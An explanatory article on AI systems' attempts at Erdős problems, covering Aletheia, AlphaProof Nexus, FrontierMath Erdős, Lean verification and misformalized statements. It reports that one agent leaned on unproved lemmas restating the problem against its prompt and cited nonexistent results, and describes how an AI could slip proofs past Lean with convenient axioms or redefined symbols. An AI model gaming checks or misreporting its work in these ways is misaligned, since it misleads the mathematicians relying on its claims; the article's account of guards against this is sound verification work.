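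Jiang and colleagues warn that 13 out of 700 "is not a proof-success rate". The 13 include problems for which Aletheia only located an existing paper, and some of the 700 had already been solved. Aletheia fully and autonomously solved two of the 700, or 0.3%.

### Problem #1051

The best of Aletheia's results is #1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. It concerns sums of the form

1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …,

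where *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on are increasing whole numbers. If they are simply 1, 2, 3, …, the sum is exactly 1. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum must be irrational when the numbers grow very fast, meaning that *a*ₙ is eventually at least *c*^(2^*n*) for some fixed *c* greater than 1.

Aletheia proved that the sum must be irrational. It assumed that the sum was a fraction *p*/*q* and derived two incompatible estimates of the tail, which is the part of the sum from the term 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁) onwards. Dropping the first few terms changes the sum only by a rational number, so we can assume that every *a*ₙ is at least 2.

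Let *P*ₙ be the product of *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Multiplying the tail by *qP*ₙ gives a whole number, because *qP*ₙ cancels the denominator *q* and the denominators of all the terms before the tail. This whole number is positive, so the tail is at least 1/(*qP*ₙ).

The growth condition sets only a minimum, so the numbers could still make wild jumps. The next step shows that a rational sum would prevent this. All the terms after 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁) add up to at most 1/*a*ₙ₊₁, so the tail is at most

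1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁) + 1/*a*ₙ₊₁.

The tail is also at least 1/(*qP*ₙ), so *a*ₙ₊₁ is at most 1.5*qP*ₙ. Each product is therefore at most a constant times the square of the previous one, so the 2^*n*-th root of *a*ₙ approaches a limit *L*. The growth condition implies that *L* is greater than 1.

For large *n*, *a*ₙ is then roughly *L*^(2^*n*). The product *P*ₙ is roughly *L*^(2·2^*n*), because the exponents 2^*n*, 2^(*n*−1), 2^(*n*−2) and so on add up to about 2·2^*n*. The first term of the tail dominates the rest, and its denominator *a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁ is roughly *L*^(3·2^*n*), so the tail is about 1/*L*^(3·2^*n*). If the sum were a fraction, the tail would be at least about 1/*L*^(2·2^*n*). For large enough *n* the tail is smaller than that, so the sum cannot be a fraction.

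The argument is short and needs no advanced theory. Feng and colleagues found only a minor error, a few strict inequalities that should have allowed equality, and Kevin Barreto formalized the proof in Lean. The proof also led to a substantial generalization by Barreto and his co-authors, to which Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think made major contributions. The AI system introduced in *LeanMarathon* later formalized the target theorems of the generalization paper, in a proof made up of 111 lemmas and theorems.

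### Aletheia's other solutions

The other full solution, to #652, needed much less. Take *n* points in the plane. For each point, count the different distances to the other points, and order these counts from lowest to highest. Erdős asked whether the *k*th count, divided by √*n*, must grow without limit as *k* increases.

Suppose the first *k* points each have at most α√*n* different distances. Then we can draw at most *k*α√*n* circles around these points so that each of the other *n* − *k* points lies on *k* circles. A 1998 theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how often *n* points can lie on a given number of circles. By this theorem, α must be at least a constant times *k*^(1/4), which answers the question.

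Aletheia attributed the theorem to a 1992 paper, but the reviewers could not find it there. Aletheia also gave the wrong exponents, though the logic still held after the correction. While Feng and colleagues were writing up their results, someone else announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro that relied on a more recent theorem.

Problem #654 asks whether, among *n* points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with the points on two perpendicular lines. The points lie in both directions from the crossing, at distances 3^10, 3^11, 3^12 and so on along one line and 2^10, 2^11, 2^12 and so on along the other. Each point is equally far from the two members of every mirror pair on the other line, so it has at most about three quarters of *n* different distances. No four points lie on a circle, because that would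 make a power of 2 equal a power of 3. Erdős had called his hope that the answer was yes "perhaps too optimistic". The solution is only partial because Erdős elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

Problem #1040 is about the area of the region where a polynomial has absolute value below 1, when the polynomial has leading coefficient 1 and all its roots lie in a given set. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether the smallest possible area depends only on the set's transfinite diameter, a measure of its size. Aletheia showed that it does not, using two sets of transfinite diameter zero. The first is the set of numbers 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, for which the area is always at least π/4. The second adds a copy of that set at a distance *R*, which allows the polynomial *z*(*z* − *R*), for which the area shrinks towards zero as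 *R* grows. For the problem's second question, Aletheia relied on a published result that holds only under extra assumptions.

The reclassified problem, #935, concerns the powerful part of a number, which keeps only the primes that occur at least twice in its factorization. Aletheia answered one of three questions by showing that the powerful part of *n*(*n*+1)(*n*+2) can exceed any multiple of *n*². For example, 9,800 = 2³ × 5² × 7² and 9,801 = 99² contain only repeated primes, and 9,802 is divisible by 13². The equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, each giving such a pair, 8*y*² and *x*², and the next number can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime. Feng and colleagues rated this "at the level of a graduate student exercise" and well known to experts.

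### A public log of attempts

In January 2026 Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician, and Mehmet Mars Seven were keeping a public record of the results of language models' attempts at open problems. Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, covers Erdős problems and questions from MathOverflow. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. Contributors could submit attempts by other leading models, such as Gemini Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5, but not by weaker ones.

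Reviewers could label an attempt incorrect, trivial, a known result, partial, plausible, accepted, or a technicality, meaning that it answered the problem as worded but not as intended. On this site, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have solved the problem, so the count of "solved" entries can include attempts that reviewers labeled incorrect. Many projects would count only accepted attempts as solutions.

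Tao cited the log when he warned that successes go viral and failures rarely get published. According to The Decoder, he put the real success rate at 1 to 2% and said the successes were clustered among the easier problems. If that rate is per problem rather than per attempt, it implies 7 to 14 successes among the roughly 700 open problems. That is plausible, since Tao's register listed eight problems with meaningful autonomous progress at about the same time.

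The estimate is still rough because volunteers chose the problems, some attempts were not reviewed, and nobody set a fixed number of tries or amount of computation. But unlike the announcements, the log gave Tao a collection of failures by the same model that had produced the January solutions.

### Google DeepMind's search for formal proofs

Another Google DeepMind team tried a different approach in the spring. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, works in Lean from the start (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a proof with gaps, and Lean reports any errors. The model then revises the proof and tries again. It can also pass a gap to AlphaProof, an older system for proving olympiad-level theorems in Lean. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs so that the search can build on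 the promising ones.

The team ran this agent on all 353 Erdős statements in Google's Formal Conjectures collection. The agent had up to 3,000 sessions for each statement, and the model could revise its proof many times in each session. The agent proved nine statements, or 2.5%, and experts checked that each expressed the original conjecture.

The abstract calls these nine of 353 "open Erdős problems", but the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from seven problems:

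- **#26, #125, #152 and #846:** unambiguously resolved.
- **#741:** marked solved, though one reading of its first part is still open.
- **#12:** two of three parts settled, so the problem is still open.
- **#138:** only a variant settled, so the problem is still open.

Problem #125, open since 1996, is one of the harder ones. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, and define *B* the same way in base 4. The question is whether the sums *a* + *b*, with *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*, make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N* for all large *N*.

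The agent proved that they do not. Its proof uses powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4, such as 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256. The largest element of *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest element of *B* below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. A similar gap appears wherever a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4. Combining the gaps from more and more of these pairs shows that, for suitable values of *N*, the share of numbers up to *N* that are sums gets arbitrarily close to zero.

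Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. The agent often relied on a single unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the prompt forbade this. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was an established result when no such result existed. A prose proof with either fault might look finished, but in Lean the unproved lemma remains visible.

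Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. This covers only successful searches, and they acknowledge that finding the tractable problems among the 353 was itself a significant expense. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved statement. The true total could well be higher, because failed searches ran until they reached the limit.

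Afterwards, the team gave the nine solved statements to a much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing Lean and reading the error messages. It also solved all nine, but #125 and #138 cost two to five times as much. The team did not test it on the 344 statements the full agent had failed to solve, so the results don't show whether it would have solved any of those. Versions with smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine.

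### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised people for using his list to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much people had worked on them. For FrontierMath Erdős he therefore picked problems whose solution, if a person found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The 68 conjectures cover 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures come from one problem, which is to find the minimum number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Each possible answer (5, 6 or 7) is a separate conjecture.

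Each AI gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023 and use standard mathematical software. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none.

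GPT-6 Astra proved Erdős Problem #126 at a cost of $247. The problem is about taking *n* different whole numbers, adding every pair, and counting the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Astra showed that the smallest possible count grows faster than any fixed multiple of log *n*.

Astra disproved #74 for $218. The problem concerns colouring the points of a network so that joined points always get different colours. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if any *n* of its points could be coloured with two after removing very few lines, however slowly the permitted number of removals grows with *n*. Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours are sufficient for the whole network.

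A third solution went slightly over the spending limit. Problem #1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(*n*−1) are an example, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra found that for any fixed fraction, there are sets whose largest number is smaller. But Epoch AI had charged the run at another model's prices, about half of Astra's real ones. At the correct prices this solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. They note that the model saw the wrong balance while it worked, and might have paced itself differently with the right one.

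Further attempts make it less likely that the result of two solutions against none was luck. Counting the benchmark run, Astra solved #74 in all six attempts, #126 in all four, #1 in two of four, and #548 and #571 in one of three each, so it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It completed between two and five attempts on most of the others, 172 in total, and none succeeded. All these attempts cost more than $220,000 in computation, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

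Requiring a Lean proof probably lowers the scores. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of prose, but according to Epoch AI its formalization took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model with a similar argument would have little chance of formalizing it for $300.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, including solutions found outside the benchmark. Many came from a large release of mathematical results by OpenAI on 6 October. The solutions did not have to meet the benchmark's limits, so the count of 17 is not a score for any model.

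OpenAI's release did include the number of problems given to the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems from across mathematics, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems. It withdrew three proofs within days. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Neither this figure nor Google DeepMind's few hundred dollars includes the failures.

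### Why the percentages do not form a trend

Each trial on Erdős problems measured something different, so the results, from just under 2% in December 2025 to 3% in September 2026, do not necessarily show slow and steady progress.

| Trial | Problems | Limit on effort | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | Everything marked open | One run over eight days | Full and partial solutions in prose, and literature finds | 13 of 700 (1.9%) |
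| Public log, January 2026 | Whatever contributors chose | None | Success as estimated by Tao | 1–2% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | Formal statements, including parts and variants | 3,000 episodes | A Lean proof | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | Chosen for interest and difficulty | $300 and 72 hours | A Lean proof or disproof | 2 of 68 (3%) for the best model |

The choice of problems matters most. Bloom estimated that before September, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as important and difficult as the 68, so solving 3% of the 68 is a much greater achievement than solving 3% of all problems marked open. The remaining open problems had also become harder in the meantime, because the easiest ones were resolved first.

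The same model's results vary enormously with the problems. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research questions its contributors have already answered, gave GPT-6 Astra ten of them in October. All had solutions of at most 12 pages, and experts graded the answers in prose. Astra got seven right, for a total of $36. Aletheia's results had shown a similar contrast in February, when most assessors accepted its answers to six of First Proof's first ten problems, according to Liu.

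Reported costs depend on whether failed attempts are counted. Adamczewski and Bloom include them and calculate roughly $10,000 for each FrontierMath solution, while Google DeepMind reports a few hundred dollars per problem. By Google DeepMind's method of counting, Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247.

Problems #74 and #126 allow the most direct comparison between the trials. Both were on Bloom's list in December 2025, when Aletheia tried every problem marked open. Aletheia solved neither, although it did not have to write its proofs in Lean. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra solved both every time Epoch AI ran it on them.

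## What a computer-checked proof settles and what it does not

Google DeepMind's formal search and FrontierMath Erdős counted only proofs that Lean accepted, and several of the January 2026 solutions also came with a Lean proof. A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly correct, but people still have to judge whether it answers the question Erdős meant to ask, whether it is new and whether it matters.

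### From an informal argument to a Lean proof

The Harmonic team's paper *Aristotle* (2025) explains how the system combines ordinary mathematical writing with Lean:

1. Aristotle writes an informal proof, or starts from one that the user supplies.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results that build on one another and have very short proofs.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
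4. It runs the translations through Lean and uses any error messages to correct them.
5. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the main theorem, a few Lean commands at a time. It also tries to prove the opposite of each goal, so that it can drop false ones.
6. If the main theorem is still unproved, Aristotle keeps the lemmas it has proved, writes new ones and returns to step 3.

Lean's error messages make a large difference to how many statements a model can prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google's collection of formal statements, includes a test on 100 statements that were not open problems. Claude Opus 5 proved about 39 of them when it had to write each proof in a single attempt, and 68 when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes.

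*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) describes how Aristotle repaired a faulty proof of #650. Given *m* whole numbers, the largest of which is *L*, and an interval of length 2*L*, the aim is to match as many of the numbers as possible with multiples of themselves in the interval, using each multiple only once. If *m* is at least 4, one can always match 2√*m* of them, rounded up, and in the worst case no more.

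ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Pro, found the main idea for proving that this many matches are always possible. The idea is to cut the interval in half and assign to each number *a* its last multiple in the left half and its first in the right half. These multiples differ by exactly *a*, so no two numbers get the same pair. If the left half contains *s* of the multiples and the right half *t*, there are at most *st* pairs. So *st* is at least *m*, and *s* + *t* is at least 2√*m*. The same count works for any subset of the numbers, so a version of Hall's theorem, a standard result on matching, shows that this many matches are possible.

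When the interval starts at a multiple of *L*, the proof matches *L* with the midpoint, and numbers that divide the midpoint have to use other multiples. ChatGPT's rule for choosing them could give two numbers the same pair. This is an easy mistake to make. If the midpoint is 15 and 5 gets its nearest multiples on either side of 15, 10 and 20, it has the same pair as the number 10. Aristotle found a rule that avoids all such clashes and, in this example, gives 5 the multiples 5 and 25.

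Van Doorn and colleagues discovered the mistake only after Aristotle had finished. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to learn how a faulty argument had led to a valid proof. An accepted Lean proof therefore does not show that the prose behind it was correct, since Aristotle may have replaced part of the argument. To get a reliable readable version, someone has to check the prose against the Lean code or write new prose, as Sothanaphan did for #728.

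### What Lean checks

A formal statement can be quite short:

```
theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The first two lines state that for every natural number *n* there is a prime *p* at least as large as *n*, so there are infinitely many primes. `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. Lean's library Mathlib already contains this theorem, so `exact Nat.exists_infinite_primes n` can replace `sorry`. For an Erdős problem the replacement may be thousands of lines long, but a person has to judge only the statement at the top and any new definitions it uses.

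Lean's kernel, its core program, checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, earlier theorems or axioms. Axioms are assumed without proof, so someone could get a proof past the kernel by adding a convenient one. The placeholder `sorry` does this to let people work on unfinished files. The rules in *Formal Conjectures* therefore allow only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. They also forbid a shortcut that accepts a compiled program's calculation without having the kernel check it.

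An AI could also change what a symbol means, so that the theorem looks the same but is easier to prove. Google's project uses two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to guard against this, and people also inspect the solutions. When Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize a proof for #367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Terence Tao's account in FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

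A bug in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through. In practice, mistakes in the statement are a much bigger concern.

### Errors in the formal statement

A misformalization is a formal statement that does not express the intended question. Contributors to Google's collection have fixed 291 of them. In 252 cases (87%), the original text was clear and accurate, and the mistake was made in translating it into formal language. Another 23 came from conventions the text left unstated, and 16 from errors in the text.

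Many of the translation errors involve details that a mathematician would not think about on paper. One definition in the collection required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition.

An AI can prove such a statement without anyone intending it. The mathematician John Baez, correcting a post about AI solutions, pointed out that Aristotle's proof of #480 was trivial because it relied on an error in the formalization. Google's project regularly runs AI provers on its statements to find these errors. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because the statement was formalized incorrectly.

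An audit of the 100 statements in the test above found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. An AI that proves a weaker statement can appear to have solved a problem it has not. Many of the 100 statements were fairly simple, so the error rate for open problems could be different.

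### Problem #124

Even a perfect translation does not help if the original question is wrong. Problem #124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of a few given whole numbers *d*, called bases, using each power at most once. The bases must be chosen so that the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

There are two versions:

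- **The harder version**, from a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, discards the smallest powers of each base, including 1. However many one discards, can the remaining powers still produce every sufficiently large number? The bases must have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.
- **The easier version** keeps all the powers, including a 1 for each base, and has no condition on common factors.

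Erdős stated the problem in three papers. In two of them, problem collections from 1997, he omitted a key hypothesis and so posed the easier version.

That version follows from a known result. According to MathWorld's *Brown's Criterion*, for a list of whole numbers in nondecreasing order, every positive whole number is a sum of different entries exactly when the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. The condition is sufficient because if sums of the earlier entries give every whole number up to *S*, including a new entry *t* no larger than *S* + 1 gives every whole number up to *S* + *t*.

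To apply the criterion, put the powers of all the bases in order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Suppose the next entry is *x*. For each base *d*, the powers already listed are 1, *d*, *d*² and so on, up to the last one before some power *d*^*e* that is at least *x*. They add up to

(*d*^*e* − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

Adding this up over the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

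Without the 1s, the argument fails at the first step. For example, the remaining powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot produce 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The hard part is showing that only finitely many numbers are missing.

Alexeev gave Aristotle the formal statement of the easier version in late November 2025, and it produced a Lean proof within hours. The statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it.

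On 30 November, Anh Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community's forum whether the AI solution to Erdős problem 124 was "a big deal". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formalization, replied that "before everyone goes crazy" someone familiar with the problem should confirm that the statement was right, and someone should check that nobody had already published a solution. He did not question the proof itself, and he thought it would be a very rare event if both checks succeeded.

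Thomas Bloom joined the thread about three hours after Nguyễn's question. He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source, but called it very easy and compared it to competition problems. He thought it might have appeared in a competition, and so in the training data. The problem had been "open" for almost 30 years, but Bloom doubted that many people had seriously thought about it. He had not tried it himself when he added it to the site.

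Bloom speculated that Erdős might have known the easy argument and miswritten the problem in 1997. But he took the argument's absence from the 1996 paper as weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it. Bloom was inclined to keep #124 open in its harder form. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

Another forum member, Joseph Myers, concluded more generally that there is "no clear binary division between solved and unsolved problems". A problem may be open because its solution is lost in an old paper, because it follows almost immediately from a known result, or because it is much easier as literally worded than its author intended. Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether the problem was open for one of these reasons or because it was hard and experts had failed to solve it.

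### Problems #75 and #1077

The flaw in #124 was easy to notice once someone saw how short the proof was. Problem #75 had a nontrivial solution, so its flaw was harder to spot. The problem concerns infinite networks that need ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable infinity) to give joined points different colours. Erdős asked whether there is such a network in which, for every ε > 0 and all sufficiently large *n*, any *n* points include more than *n*^(1−ε) with no lines between them.

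Aletheia's answer was yes, and its proof used a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem provides networks that need ℵ₁ colours, but whose finite parts need many colours only if they are enormous. The proof uses one in which any *n* points need at most about log log *n* colours. Points of the same colour have no lines between them, so the most common colour gives a set of at least about *n*/log log *n* unconnected points, which is more than *n*^(1−ε) when *n* is large enough.

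The proof was correct, and Bloom's website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But that paper left out the condition that the network itself should have only ℵ₁ points, which Erdős had included in two other papers. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission only when they consulted outside experts.

A different Google model had worked on a stronger form of the listed question, in which a fixed share of the *n* points must have no lines between them. Each point in its network is a pair (*x*, *y*) with *x* before *y*, and lines join (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). If we randomly put each coordinate in one of two groups, on average a quarter of any *n* pairs have *x* in the first group and *y* in the second. No two of these pairs are joined, because the shared coordinate would have to be in both groups. The proof is valid after a repair that assumes the continuum hypothesis,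 but the network has far more than ℵ₁ points. A check in Lean would have given no grounds to reject either argument, because both prove what was asked on the website.

An AI found a trivial counterexample to an earlier wording of #1077. In such cases the useful result is a better statement of the problem, which was also part of the result for #728.

### Formalizing old proofs

People have also used these tools to formalize proofs that mathematicians had published long before, which is much of the reason Tao's register has so many formalizations. The mathematical ideas come from the original proof, and Aristotle can use that proof to guide its search, which is easier than finding an argument from scratch.

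By late 2026, Google's collection had 2,923 solved statements, about two thirds of them from Erdős problems. A formal proof was known for 1,234 of the solved statements, or 42%. The rest still depend on people having read the original proofs carefully, and some of those proofs are in obscure papers that few people have read.

Formalization can reveal errors that readers missed. The Harmonic team says Aristotle caught subtle mistakes in a popular textbook during its training. Formalization can also make later proofs easier, because once a theorem is in a shared library, other Lean users can cite it, as Aristotle did with Kummer's theorem for #728.

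Known theorems are also useful for testing new definitions. If Lean accepts a disproof of something mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong. This is one reason Google's collection includes solved variants and simple test cases alongside the open problems.

The same tools work on recent proofs. ChatGPT wrote the Lean version of Alexeev and Dustin Mixon's counterexample to #707, although it had not found the counterexample.

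### Should AI results need a Lean proof?

*LeanMarathon* argues that proofs discovered with AI are exactly the ones for which prose is not enough to guarantee correctness. A language model can produce convincing arguments faster than experts can check them. The blog post *Accelerating mathematics* says that with a Lean proof, the model "can no longer lie to you", though the proof may still be clumsy.

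Feng and colleagues are less enthusiastic about formal verification. Their main difficulties were flawed or misread questions, solutions that already existed, and ideas an AI might have taken from the literature without credit. They wrote that "formal verification cannot help with any of these difficulties". They spent less time checking correctness than checking the literature and what the questions meant. During these last two checks, the number of apparently new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five.

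Lean would have rejected the wrong proofs behind most of Aletheia's answers, saving experts a lot of time. But it could have accepted the 50 answers that were correct but addressed a different question from the one intended, if the formal statements had contained the same misunderstandings.

Feng and colleagues' verdict on the meaning of a question is too strong. Most of the misunderstandings arose because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's site. If a person had written the formal statements in advance, Aletheia could not have chosen a different meaning. Mathematicians later used an existing formal statement from Google's collection to confirm an AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

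Writing a formal statement can also expose a badly posed question. Problem #978 asks whether a polynomial of degree *k* has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed several extra conditions. One condition excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of the same prime, because the answer for those is obviously no. But formalizing a problem does not always expose a mistake in it, and a careful translator of #75 would have copied Erdős's.

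Feng and colleagues are right about novelty. Google froze a set of 100 open statements for testing AI systems, and 17 of them have since become "solved". Three of the 17 already had solutions in the literature. A formal proof of any of those three would have been just as valid, but it would not have made the result new.

A strict requirement would also exclude correct results that are hard to express in Lean. Erdős problems are unusually well suited to Lean because most need only elementary definitions. In November 2025, Buzzard noted that Mathlib lacked definitions of the two quantities compared in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in number theory, so the conjecture could not even be stated with it. AI is making this less of an obstacle. About a month after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Alexeev, by then at OpenAI,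 had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalization, even though a gap in Mathlib made the formalization very long.

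## How people and AI divided the work

Solving an Erdős problem involves choosing the problem, deciding what its wording means, finding an idea, proving each step, checking the argument, searching for earlier proofs and writing up the result. A solution counts as autonomous if the AI found the idea and proved the steps, even if people did everything else, as happened with #728. In other cases, people also did some of the mathematics.

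### Problem #367: a missing identity

Like #935, problem #367 is about powerful parts. A number's powerful part keeps only its repeated primes, so the powerful part of 12 = 2² × 3 is 4. Erdős asked whether, for each fixed *k*, the product of the powerful parts of *k* consecutive numbers starting at *n* is never much larger than *n*². *Problem #367*, a copy of the website's page from 14 January 2026, gives two versions of the question. The weaker version allows the product to grow slightly faster than *n*², up to *n*^(2+ε) for any ε > 0, while the stronger one allows only a constant times *n*².

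For one or two consecutive numbers, both versions are true because a number's powerful part is no larger than the number. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn argued that the stronger version fails for three or more, since the product is at least a constant times *n*² log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

One can obtain a bound of this size from the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1. Aletheia used the equation's solutions in #935 to get pairs of consecutive numbers, 8*y*² and *x*². The product of their powerful parts is already about *n*², so the extra factor of log *n* has to come from the next number, *x*² + 1.

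In order of size, the solutions start with *x* = 3, 17 and 99. The remainders of *x* on division by 5^*r* repeat every 6 × 5^(*r*−1) solutions, and each cycle contains an *x* for which *x*² + 1 is divisible by 5^*r*. For 5² = 25, the first such *x* is the seventh solution, 114,243. The solutions grow exponentially, so log *n* for the *m*th solution is roughly proportional to *m*. Since the first cycle contains a suitable solution, 5^*r* is at least a constant times log *n* for that solution.

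Van Doorn's own argument depended on an identity he had not proved. Terence Tao gave it to Gemini Deep Think. In the post that FeedBagel quotes, Tao reported that the model had proved the identity in about ten minutes and found the rest of the argument sound. He then spent about half an hour converting this proof by hand into a more elementary one for the website. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to produce the Lean version in two to three hours.

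The AI supplied a necessary step, but van Doorn had already found the strategy and identified exactly what was missing. The result is also only partial. It does not affect the weaker version of the question, because log *n* grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

### Problem #1026: two days in December

Problem #1026 comes from a 1975 paper in which Erdős recalled a theorem he had proved with George Szekeres. They had shown that any list of *k*² + 1 different numbers includes *k* + 1 that increase or decrease from left to right. Erdős wanted a version about the sum of the selected numbers rather than their count, but he did not make the question precise.

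In a blog post of 8 December 2025, Tao explained it as a game. Alice divides her coins into *n* piles and puts them in a row. Bob may take any selection of piles whose sizes never decrease or never increase from left to right. The largest share of the coins he can guarantee himself is *c*(*n*). With three piles, he can always take the two largest, which contain at least two thirds of the coins. Alice can limit him to barely more than that by making the middle pile slightly smaller than the other two.

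Several people developed this version of the problem. Desmond Weisenberg proposed studying the guaranteed share when the problem appeared on the site in September. Van Doorn asked how that share behaves for large *n*, and Thomas Bloom accepted this as a reasonable reading of Erdős. Stijn Cambie showed that with *k*² piles Alice can keep Bob's share to about 1/*k*. He also calculated *c*(*n*) for up to nine piles and conjectured that *c*(*k*²) is exactly 1/*k*.

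On 7 December, Aristotle proved Cambie's conjecture in Lean while Alexeev was running it on many of the open problems. Its proof turned the piles into squares packed inside a larger shape. Each square's side is the size of its pile. The coordinates of its top right corner are the most coins Bob could collect from an increasing selection that ends with that pile and the most he could collect from a decreasing selection that ends with it.

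No two of these squares overlap. For any two piles, the one further right can extend either an increasing or a decreasing selection that ends with the other, so its square lies entirely to the right of the other square or entirely above it. All the squares fit inside a large square whose side *S* is the most Bob can collect. If the pile sizes add up to 1, the squares have a total area of at least 1/*n*, so *S* is at least 1/√*n*, which equals 1/*k* when there are *k*² piles.

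Within an hour, KoishiChan had derived the same result directly from Erdős and Szekeres's theorem. AI tools then searched for an earlier proof and found none, but an ordinary Google Scholar search led to a 2016 paper by Jonathan Tidor, Victor Wang and Ben Yang that contained the result.

That left the numbers of piles that are not perfect squares. Tao had AlphaEvolve search for divisions that leave Bob with as little as possible, for up to 16 piles. After an hour its scores were close to simple fractions, such as 3/7, 2/5 and 3/8 for six, seven and eight piles. Tao arranged the fractions until he saw a pattern, and Alexeev expressed it in one formula:

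*c*(*k*² + 2*a* + 1) = *k*/(*k*² + *a*), for any whole number *a* from −*k* to *k*.

For example, *k* = 2 and *a* = 1 give seven piles and a share of 2/5.

AlphaEvolve's divisions could show only that Bob's share is no higher than this. To prove that he always gets this much, Lawrence Wu connected the game to another Erdős problem, #106, about the greatest total side length of *n* squares packed inside a unit square. *A note on the Erdős conjecture about square packing* (Baek, Koizumi and Ueoro, 2024) had settled the case where all the sides are parallel, as they are in the game. Together with an older paper by Iwan Praton, its theorem limits the total side length to (*k* + *a*/*k*) times the side of the large square. The pile sizes add up to 1, so *S* is at least *k*/(*k*² + *a*), as the formula requires.

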